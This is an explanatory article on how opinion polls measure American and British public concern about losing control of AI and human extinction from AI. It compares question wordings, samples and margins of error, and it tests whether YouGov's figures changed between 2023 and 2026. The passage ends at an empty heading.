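# Has public worry about losing control of AI fallen? How to tell, and what explains changes in existential-risk concern

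## What is being measured, and how surveys detect change

For about a decade, pollsters have asked the public whether they fear that humanity will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) or that AI will destroy humanity. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* how policymakers, campaigners and AI companies can use the answers. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, choose the sample and time the survey.

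One American series shows the difficulty of telling whether worry has fallen. On 3 April 2023, the British polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would end the human race. Of these, 19% said "very" and 27% "somewhat", a total of 46%. In late 2024, 36% of a smaller YouGov sample were concerned. In YouGov's *Survey* (2026), which ran from 31 March to 2 April 2026, 45% were.

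Measured fear of AI fell ten points from 2023 to 2024 and then rose nine, a net change of one point over the whole three years. A writer can therefore report a fall or a rise, depending on which years they compare. Which comparison deserves trust depends on what the question measures and how much two surveys can differ when opinion has not changed.

### Loss of control and existential risk

Loss of control is a situation in which humanity can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A familiar fear is that an AI system nobody can stop will pursue aims people do not share and cause human extinction, but loss of control and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other.

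Loss of control of AI and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. If AI systems ran power grids, banks and armies so thoroughly that no government could switch them off or change their aims, humanity would have lost control, even if people went on living, perhaps comfortably. This would arguably also be an existential catastrophe if humanity never regained a say over its own future, because its prospects would have collapsed for good, but not if engineers restored control after ten years. Humanity could also go extinct without losing control of AI, for example if a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone and the system did exactly what its users told it to do.

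YouGov's wording doesn't specify how AI would end humanity, so a respondent who pictures a runaway machine and one who pictures the terrorists' virus give the same answer. The second kind of fear is common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, commented that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 72% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would lead to the creation of harmful weapons. The extinction figure is therefore a rough measure of fear of losing control, because it includes people who fear misuse and excludes those who expect humanity to lose control but survive.

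In the same YouGov survey, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", compared with 45% for extinction. The oversight item seems closer to loss of control, but it does not measure that fear either, because someone may dislike a decline in oversight without expecting it to become irreversible. For example, a hospital that lets software allocate its beds has reduced human oversight, but it can take the job back the following week.

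In surveys, "control" can also mean a person's control over AI in their own life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, found that 57% of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. It also found that 61% wanted more control over how it is used, up from 55% a year earlier. A person might want more control because a company has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot, without believing that humanity is losing control of the technology. Someone who never uses a computer may still believe that it is. The share of Americans who want more control over AI therefore doesn't, on its own, measure worry about humanity losing control of it.

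Another part of the Pew study comes closer to measuring worry about losing control of AI. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of that group, 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, or about one in ten of all adults. Even this category is broad. It includes a respondent who complained that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about legislatures at least as much as about the technology.

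### Concern, likelihood, salience and unease

Dreksler and colleagues distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act on it. Reports of public "worry" about AI often mix these three measures with a fourth, whether AI is on people's minds at all. All four need to be kept separate.

In a *concern question*, respondents report how concerned or worried they are about a named outcome. YouGov, for example, asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The weakness of these questions is that "concerned" can refer to how bad the outcome would be or how likely it is. Someone who thinks extinction would be the worst thing imaginable, but next to impossible, can honestly answer either "very concerned" or "not at all concerned".

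A *likelihood question* is about how probable the respondent thinks the outcome is, as in "How likely is it that AI will end the human race?" Answers to likelihood questions can differ from answers about concern. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God the figures were 62% and 42%, so it ranked well above AI on likelihood but below it on concern. Perhaps some believers see nothing to dread in an act of God. A fall in concern about AI therefore would not prove that people had come to think the outcome less probable.

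*Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind, which differs from how worrying people say it is when asked. A pollster can measure it by asking, "Which two issues matter most to you?" Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument*. In the poll, 27% said human extinction because of AI was likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. These results don't show that the quarter "don't care", as the title claims, because voters who rank the cost of living and health care higher may still care about AI.

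Another way to measure salience is an *unprompted question*, in which the pollster asks people to name threats without giving them a list ("What, if anything, might cause human extinction?"). The difference matters because a prompt can itself produce concern. Early in its second 2023 poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. YouGov's explanation is that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

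*General unease* is a negative feeling about AI that isn't tied to a particular outcome. Pew measures it by asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Much of this has little to do with extinction. Among adults who rated AI's risks as high, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern has kept rising and links it to jobs. If someone stops fearing an AI rebellion and starts fearing unemployment, they will report less concern on a question about extinction, but their answer to Pew's question may not change.

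### Same people or new people

Most opinion trends come from *repeated cross-sections*, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Surveys of this kind, including YouGov's three readings, can show that the share of people holding a view has changed, overall or within a group, but not that any individual has changed their mind. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Some liberals surely did change their minds, but the 19-point rise doesn't show how many, because some people who called themselves liberal in 2026 may have used a different label in 2023 and held the same view of AI all along.

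A *panel* settles that sort of doubt because the pollster questions the same people again. If 450 out of 1,000 people are concerned in two different years, a panel can show whether they are the same 450, or whether 200 people stopped worrying while another 200 started. Survey companies also use "panel" for the pool of people who have agreed to take their surveys, and YouGov and Pew both draw on such a pool. Their published totals are still snapshots unless someone links each member's earlier answers to the later ones.

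Even repeated cross-sections are scarce. Researchers at Purdue University and their collaborators have collected about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, but pollsters seldom asked the same question twice. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes most surveys as snapshots of a single moment. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments and research institutions to fund standardised tracking.

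### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

In a *probability sample*, the pollster invites people at random, and nearly everyone in the population has some chance of being invited. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses and asking for the adult with the next birthday. An *opt-in online panel*, such as YouGov's, consists of people who signed up on their own, and the pollster picks respondents from it so that the sample resembles the population.

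Random sampling has the firmer theory behind it, but its samples still depend on who agrees to take part. Pew's 2025 survey had a response rate of 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out. Volunteer samples carry a particular risk, because volunteers may differ from other people in ways that no census records. If people who sign up for online surveys use AI more than other people do, and if users feel differently about extinction from non-users, the overall estimate will be wrong. This bias matters less for measuring change, because a sample that overstates concern by three points in both years still gives the right difference. The difference will be wrong if the bias itself changes, for example because the company has changed how it recruits.

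*Weighting* corrects for imbalances a pollster can measure. If half of a sample has a university degree but only a third of the population does, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a third. YouGov's 2026 survey adjusted for gender, age, race, education, region, past votes, party and voter registration. The weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so the most heavily weighted respondent had nearly a hundred times the influence of the least heavily weighted.

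Weighting makes a survey less precise, which widens its *margin of error*, the range around a figure within which the true value would fall in about 95 of 100 surveys if chance in drawing the sample were the only source of error. For a simple random sample of 1,099 people and a figure near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,099), or about 2.96 percentage points. YouGov gives 3.8 for its 2026 survey because of the weights, which have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809. By a common approximation, they multiply the variance by 1 + 0.809², or 1.65, a factor statisticians call the *design effect*. The margin grows by the square root of that factor, 1.29, which brings it to 3.8. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 660 people, and its 45% is compatible with a true value between roughly 41% and 49%.

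Pew's 2025 survey, with 5,023 respondents, has a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. A margin of error doesn't account for badly worded questions or for people who never answer surveys. For an opt-in panel, the calculation also assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. The margin for a change between two surveys is wider than the margin for either one alone, because the change includes the sampling error of both.

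### Why familiarity and education might matter

If worry about AI did fall after 2023, an obvious possible cause is that people got used to AI. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every morning may come to see it as office equipment rather than a threat to civilisation. Education may also reduce worry, because schooling should help people tell a film plot from an engineering problem, and graduates may expect to gain more from the technology.

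Using AI regularly and being more educated could just as plausibly increase worry. Regular use can show people how capable the systems have become, and educated people are more likely to have encountered researchers' arguments for taking the danger seriously. People may also read about AI because they are already worried. Dreksler, Law and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it overall, but can be more concerned about certain risks.

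"Familiarity" also covers at least three things: having heard of AI, using it, and knowing how it works. These need not rise together or affect opinion in the same way. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, but people can hear a lot about AI without using it. Pew Research Center (2025) allows a sharper comparison by knowledge, because it surveyed AI experts as well as 5,410 ordinary adults. Even a large difference in opinion between those two groups would be hard to interpret, because people who were frightened of AI may have chosen other careers.

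## Choosing a question to follow over time

In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. That same month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, estimated that 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The 35-point gap is more than three times the largest change in YouGov's concern figures between 2023 and 2026. Both polls can be right because they asked different questions. But a writer who compared YouGov's 2023 figure with a later answer to a question like Rethink Priorities' would wrongly report a collapse in public worry.

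### One sample, several answers

Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online service whose members take part in paid studies, and kept the 2,444 American adults who passed its attention checks. It then used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, and weighted each group by its share of the adult population. The percentages are therefore estimates for all American adults, and they differ widely even though they come from the same respondents.

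| What respondents judged | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction within 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| AI causing human extinction within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| The single most likely cause of human extinction | AI | 4% |
| Their own daily worry about AI's negative effects | A fair amount or more | 28% |

The first two figures differ because of the time limit. Anyone who thinks extinction moderately likely within ten years should think it at least as likely within fifty, so the extra 13 points come from people who expect the danger later. YouGov's likelihood question had no time limit, which probably explains part of the gap between 22% and 44%. The answer options may explain more. A slightly worried respondent could tell Rethink Priorities that extinction was "only slightly likely" and fall outside the 22%. In YouGov's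 poll, the same person might have chosen "somewhat likely", which counts towards the 44%.

A time limit in the question also makes a trend harder to interpret. "Within the next 10 years" meant by 2033 to someone answering in 2023, and will mean by 2036 to someone answering in 2026. A person who has always expected a catastrophe in 2035 would answer differently in those two years, even though their view hadn't changed. This shift hardly matters when the question asks about the next fifty or a hundred years.

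The 4% figure is lowest because respondents could choose only one cause. Someone who gives nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance may well be among the 22%, but they will choose nuclear war, as 42% of the sample did. If everyone's estimate for AI doubled and nuclear war still came first, AI's share would not change. It could also rise without any new fear of AI if people stopped worrying about one of the alternatives. A similar effect may partly explain why 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change, and some of the Republicans who did not choose it seem to have chosen AI instead. Asking people to pick the top threat is a reasonable way to compare threats, but a poor way to track concern about any one of them over time.

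### What "concerned" can mean

Questions about concern let respondents say they are concerned about several risks at once, so they don't have to choose between them. But "concern" can mean how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be or, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, how anxious the respondent feels.

This ambiguity, which critics usually treat as a reason to distrust the level of concern, also affects the trend. Extinction would be about as bad in 2026 as in 2023, so people who answer according to how bad it would be should hardly change their answers. Suppose half of respondents answer this way and half answer according to how likely extinction is. If the share concerned in the second half falls from 50% to 30%, the overall figure falls by only ten points, which understates how far expectations have dropped. The proportion of respondents who read the question each way might also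 change. After a year of news stories about experts' probability estimates, more respondents might take the question to be about probability, and the figure could fall even if nobody had changed their beliefs about AI.

Small changes in the named outcome matter too. Five months after YouGov found 45% concerned about the end of the human race, Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and a potential threat is easier to be concerned about.

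To separate worry from judgments of probability, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The researchers concluded that a large "concerned" share does not imply that many people are emotionally caught up in the issue. That seems right, with two reservations. First, they had no comparable figure for other dangers, and people can take a danger seriously without thinking about it daily, as many do when they insure against house fires. Second, the worry they measured was mostly not about extinction. It was more closely associated with a general expectation of net harm from AI than with a belief that AI might wipe people out, perhaps because losing a job is easier to picture.

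The daily-worry question is useful for tracking change because the researchers asked it again. In early June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) put it to a new sample of 2,407 adults, shortly after the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had published a statement calling extinction from AI a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The share worrying little or not at all fell from 72% in April to 68% in June. A randomly chosen adult from the June sample had a 52% chance of being more worried than one from the April sample, where 50% would mean no difference. So after about seven weeks of unusually alarming news, answers to the same question had changed by only about four points, which may have been chance. Changing the wording had made a larger difference, producing figures from 4% to 28% within the April sample alone.

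Questions about importance are arguably a worse measure of fear of losing control, though they can look like a better one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults call it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Most people would also say it is important to keep aeroplanes in the air, but they board them without worrying.

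### Asking for a number

To find out what people expect, a pollster can ask for a probability. In its June poll, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15% (half of adults gave less, half gave more), and the most common answer was about 1%. About 13% would have said exactly zero.

A toy example shows how all three can be true. Five people who answer 1, 1, 15, 33 and 80 have an average of 26, a median of 15 and a most common answer of 1. If the last person's answer drops from 80 to 30, the average falls by ten points, but the median and the most common answer don't change. The average can therefore fall a lot when only the most worried people have become less worried, and they may still be among the most worried. Rethink Priorities recommends publishing the whole distribution, which is close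 to essential for measuring a trend.

Numbers have an advantage over verbal labels because they can show movement within a category. A person who goes from 2% to 12% now thinks extinction is six times as likely, but may still call it "slightly likely". However, many respondents are not used to thinking in percentages, and the researchers warned that someone who writes one down doesn't necessarily grasp what it implies. Very small chances are especially hard to report. A person who thinks the odds are one in a million and answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0, which means impossible, and 1, which is ten thousand times too high.

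### Letting people name the threats

All these questions prompt respondents to think about AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of existential risks, avoids this by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI among the three. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The share of respondents counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later survey in 2026.

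The rise is striking, but the Observatory acknowledges that its method is rough. The latest survey had 300 participants, all from Prolific, which gives a margin of error of about five points even if we treat them as a random sample. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 15% to 34%. Some participants did not take the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. For these reasons, the Observatory puts little weight on the 34% figure alone and more on the upward trend.

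That defence is sensible as long as the flaws stay the same from year to year, but two of them may have changed. One is vocabulary, since someone who wrote "technology" in 2022 and meant AI was not counted, but would probably write "AI" now. The other is the pool of participants. Prolific's members take part in many studies, a growing number of them presumably about AI, so they may have become more aware of the danger than other people. Neither change seems likely to explain a rise from 7% to 34%, but either could exaggerate it.

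When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 figure, a reader objected that a place in the top three reveals little about probability. Two participants may both list AI third, even if one thinks human extinction is practically impossible and the other expects it. The Observatory had also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no extinction risk from AI. This is the best argument for keeping the question open-ended. The two methods usually produced similar trends.

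Rethink Priorities ran a larger and more careful version in Great Britain in the summer of 2024. It asked 1,452 adults to name the three things most likely to lead to extinction in the next 100 years. It then used a language model to sort the answers into categories, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the adult population. An estimated 9% named AI, compared with 25% who named asteroids or other cosmic events. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%.

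A year earlier, YouGov had shown Britons a list of threats and let them pick up to three, and 17% had picked AI or robots. That was nearly twice the share who named AI in the open survey, but fewer people picked climate change from the list, 38% against 58% in the open survey. One reason is that most people in YouGov's poll seem to have picked two items, while almost everyone in the open survey filled in all three spaces. That should have lowered AI's share in YouGov's poll too, which makes the 17% harder to dismiss.

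The researchers offered two explanations. People may not think of extinction by AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it in print. Or they may think of it but leave it out because it might look silly, whereas seeing it on a polling company's list makes it a respectable answer. The second explanation would make the Existential Risk Observatory's series harder to interpret, since part of the rise could come from people losing their embarrassment about a fear they already had.

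In its 2023 American poll, Rethink Priorities tested indirectly whether people were embarrassed to say they thought extinction by AI was likely. It asked respondents what share of the population thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they would rather not admit to. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held this view themselves. The gap is equally consistent with some people keeping quiet and with people being bad at guessing what others think.

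The framing of an open question also influences the answers. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today, and from January to July 2026 no more than 1% in any month named the advance of computers or technology. The Existential Risk Observatory got 34% in the same year because its participants were already thinking about extinction when they began to write. Gallup's respondents had to think of AI ahead of the government, prices and immigration, and the word "today" makes them less likely to name a danger most of them would place in the future. Asking voters for their top issues has the same effect, which is one reason only 6% chose AI in the poll that Jain reported. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

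### How awareness can rise while concern falls

Between April 2023 and April 2024, the unprompted American figure rose from 12% to 15%. Over roughly the same period, YouGov's prompted concern fell from 46% to 36% by late 2024. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 120 name AI without help and 460 say they are concerned once a pollster mentions it. Even if everyone who names AI is also concerned, that leaves 340 people who are concerned only when somebody brings it up. Suppose 30 of them start to think of AI on their own, and another 100 lose their concern. These ordinary changes raise awareness from 12% to 15% and lower concern from 46% to 36%. The answers of the 340 are likely to be the least stable, because many of them may have formed their opinion in the few seconds after hearing the question.

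The two measures can also diverge because people can name a danger without fearing it. A person who has read several articles about extinction by AI and found them unconvincing may still write "AI" in the third space because nothing else comes to mind. More coverage can make AI easier to think of while also giving people reasons not to worry. A prompted question about a definite outcome is therefore better for tracking fear, while an open question is better for tracking salience, provided nobody joins its results to a prompted series and presents them as one trend.

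### Describing AI in human terms

Pollsters also have to define AI for respondents, and some suspect that the definition alone can frighten people. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Monmouth University had found 9% a few months earlier. Some of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Rethink Priorities offered finer shades of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way didn't have to choose "equal". Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might have made respondents imagine something hostile.

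*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to something that isn't human. The language appeared in texts that participants read, not in survey questions. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of these texts used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other half used "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

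The human-sounding texts had no detectable effect on concern about loss of human control. The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both technologies combined, the results were about seven times as probable if the language had no effect as if it had one, and the researchers treat anything above three as moderate evidence. For language models alone, the factor was an inconclusive 1.9, and most people now picture chatbots when a pollster says "AI". The study also can't rule out an effect that builds up over years of reading about machines that think and decide. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a phrase like Monmouth's could explain a 39-point gap.

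The warnings strongly affected some opinions. People who read them thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The result on loss of control was inconclusive because the researchers, to avoid repetition, used different statements before and after the reading. Beforehand, participants judged, for example, whether AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is hard to deny. Afterwards, they judged, among other things, whether humans may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off.

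Average agreement fell in all five groups. Among people who had read a plain description of recommendation systems, it fell from 3.18 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Reading about how Netflix chooses films can't plausibly explain a drop in fear of losing control of AI. The second set of statements was simply harder to agree with. This doesn't affect the main comparison, between people who read human-sounding texts and people who read plain ones, because both saw the same two sets. But it makes the test of the warnings unreliable, because Hou and colleagues compared the warnings group only with its own earlier answers. That group's score fell least, from 3.21 to 3.07, so the warnings may well have increased fear, with the harder statements masking the increase.

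### What a tracking question needs

If a pollster rewords a question between two years, the effect of the new wording can't be separated from a real change in opinion, because nobody was asked the new version in the earlier year. The wording therefore has to stay fixed, as do the answer options, the time limit and any description of AI. Staying with one pollster also helps. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 55% of people favoured having a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and estimated 70%.

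The question should also stay in the same place in the questionnaire, because prompts can raise concern, as YouGov's second poll of April 2023 suggested. If a pollster asks about AI and extinction first in one year, and after ten questions about weapons, fraud and unemployment in another, the second figure may be higher for that reason alone.

The question also needs a "not sure" option. Rethink Priorities worried that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject produce pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot. Without that option, these are mixed in with real opinions, and the share who say they are concerned can change as the subject becomes familiar merely because fewer people are guessing. With it, readers can at least see how many people are unsure. Suppose 40% are concerned, 40% are not and 20% are unsure, and some years later the figures are 45%, 50% and 5%. Concern has risen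 by five points among all adults but fallen from 50% to 47% among those with an opinion.

Finally, the question should name a definite outcome. "The end of the human race" is definite, but it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard talk for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using wording adapted from a survey of AI researchers. This wording covers both futures but doesn't show which one a respondent has in mind. A pollster interested in loss of control could ask about it separately, for instance with "How likely is it that, within the next 50 years, humans will permanently lose the ability to correct or stop AI systems?" A second question could ask how bad that would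 be.

A flawed question that a pollster has repeated word for word since 2023 may be more useful for judging change than an excellent one first asked last month, because the new question has no earlier results to compare with. A pollster who wants to improve the wording can ask a random half of one sample the old version and the other half the new version. The difference between the halves estimates how much the new wording shifts the answers, and the pollster can take that shift into account when comparing later figures with earlier ones.

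## Testing whether the figure has moved

Since April 2023, YouGov has repeated its question about AI ending the human race with almost no change in wording. Adding the "very" and "somewhat" concerned gives this series:

| Dates | Sample | Very | Somewhat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
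| 2024, probably March | – | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The series starts with the very large poll by YouGov (2023) and the smaller one that YouGov ran a few days later. YouGov (2023) asked again in November, and YouGov (2024) found a lower figure, 39%. The 36% figure is second-hand, reported by Nanji in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* for the marketing site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) published both figures for 2025, and YouGov (2026) published the one for April 2026.

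A one-point difference here isn't evidence of a change, because YouGov rounds its figures. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and reported that 14% were very concerned, 26% somewhat concerned and 41% one or the other. The first two figures add up to 40%, so the unrounded shares evidently came to slightly more. Adding two rounded figures can give a total that is as much as a point too high or too low.

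### Is the change larger than chance?

The test starts with the *standard error*, which is roughly how much a poll's figure typically differs from the figure the same method would give with an unlimited sample. A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. YouGov gives a margin of 3.8 points for April 2026, so the standard error is 3.8 / 1.96, or 1.94 points.

For the other polls, the standard error has to be estimated from the sample size. With simple random sampling, it would be √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110), or 1.44 points, in December 2024. Multiplying by 1.29, the factor by which weighting widened the April 2026 margin, raises it to 1.86 points. The same calculation gives 0.45 points for 3 April 2023 because that poll's sample was very large.

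Borrowing the factor of 1.29 is a guess, but it seems a safe one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 American adults, which corresponds to a factor of 1.30. Even if the weights in December 2024 had doubled the variance, the standard error would be only about 2.0.

Because the samples are separate, the standard error of the change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the rise from December 2024 to April 2026, that is √(1.86² + 1.94²), or 2.69 points. The rise was nine points, 3.3 times the standard error. If opinion had stayed the same, chance would produce a change of more than 2 standard errors in either direction about one time in twenty, and a change of more than 3.3 about one time in a thousand.

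| Comparison | Change | Standard error | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 to December 2024 | −10 | 1.9 | 5.2 | −14 to −6 |
| December 2024 to April 2026 | +9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | +4 to +14 |
| 3 April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −5 to +3 |
| 3 April to November 2023 | −3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −6 to 0 |
| March to June 2025 | +6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | +1 to +11 |

(The last row assumes that the March 2025 sample was about as large as the others.)

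Sampling error can't plausibly explain either the ten-point fall or the nine-point recovery. Rounding can't explain the recovery either, since even a seven-point rise would be 2.6 standard errors. Over the whole three years, the data are compatible with anything from a five-point fall to a three-point rise, so "no detectable change" is a more accurate description than "no change".

Checking only whether two margins of error overlap is a mistake, as the comparison between March and June 2025 shows. The margin around 37% runs from about 33% to 41%, and the margin around 43% runs from about 39% to 47%. These ranges overlap, yet chance would produce a six-point difference only about one time in forty. Overlapping margins are compatible with a real change because two samples are unlikely to err by their full margins in opposite directions at once.

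### The danger of picking the lowest point

These ratios slightly overstate the evidence for a change, because December 2024 was chosen for being the lowest reading. Even if concern had never moved, one poll would have come out lowest by chance, and comparing the other polls with it would show an apparent fall and recovery.

One remedy is to test several polls together. The four polls from December 2024 to April 2026 average about 40%, and they lie 2.2, 1.7, 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors from that average. The squares of these distances add up to about 16. If concern had been constant, the sum would average 3 and would reach 16 about one time in a thousand. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences among the four polls, whichever of them a writer chooses to stress.

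The December 2024 sample may also have been unusually calm. Nanji reported that 72% of respondents were not concerned about losing their jobs or having their hours cut because of AI, compared with 55% of employed people in April 2026. The gap may only mean that the 72% includes people without jobs. But YouGov also found that 34% expected AI's effects on society to be negative in December, compared with 40% in March 2025.

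Averaging neighbouring polls makes the result depend less on any one sample. The December 2024 and March 2025 polls average 36.5%, and the June 2025 and April 2026 polls average 44%. The difference is 7.5 points, or nearly four standard errors. The recovery still appears in the averages, though it is probably slightly smaller than nine points.

The question about jobs also helps check whether YouGov's pool of volunteers has changed. If the company had started recruiting more anxious people, concern about jobs should have risen along with concern about extinction. Among employed Americans, concern about jobs was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. This doesn't rule out a change in recruitment that affected only views on extinction, but such a change would be odd.

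### What people had answered just before

All these calculations assume that the polls differ only in date, but the polls also differ in what respondents had been thinking about when they reached the extinction question.

YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023 had three questions, and the last was about extinction. The first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The second told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a six-month pause in some AI development and feared "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a pause. These two questions were very likely to make people nervous about AI before they answered the one about extinction. YouGov received comments on the poll from journalists and social media users.

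YouGov responded with a poll on 7–11 April that asked about extinction from any cause before asking about AI and eight other threats. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause later. The 10% of respondents who called extinction by AI "impossible" were not asked how concerned they were. The total who were concerned was again 46%.

That is reassuring, but it isn't a clean test of question order, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the technology leaders' warning could have lowered concern about AI, while a run of questions on the end of humanity could have raised it. With 1,000 respondents, chance could also have hidden a difference of about four points. A clean test would have split one sample randomly in half and asked each half the questions in a different order.

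The pause question shows that two YouGov polls in the same month can differ by eight points with no change in wording. On 3 April, 69% supported a pause. A few days later, YouGov showed the same wording to about a third of a second sample, chosen at random, and support was 61%. Wording hardly mattered within the second poll, where support was 57% without the leaders' warning and 60% with both the warning and a reply from critics. The drop from 69% to 61% therefore probably came from something outside the question, perhaps because the questionnaire was new or the open letter calling for the pause was less fresh in people's minds.

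The setting was different again in April 2026, when the extinction question was the last of 30 that YouGov published. YouGov also asked 55 questions that it did not publish. Before the extinction question, people were asked about AI's effects on jobs, ten possible harms chosen at random from a list of fifteen, whether AI might become conscious, and whether they trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force. These questions might well have frightened people, but they might also have made extinction seem remote compared with dangers they find easier to believe in, such as deepfakes, which concerned 81%. We can't tell from the published results which effect was stronger.

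YouGov's AI surveys from 2024 onwards resemble one another much more closely. They share a set of questions about feelings, jobs and society, and some of the answers have been very stable. For example, 54% described themselves as "cautious" about AI in the first 2024 survey, 53% in December and 54% in April 2026. In these surveys, the extinction figures are 39%, 36%, 37%, 43% and 45%, so concern rose overall. The rise began some time after December 2024, and most of it had happened by June 2025.

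### Was the earlier fall real?

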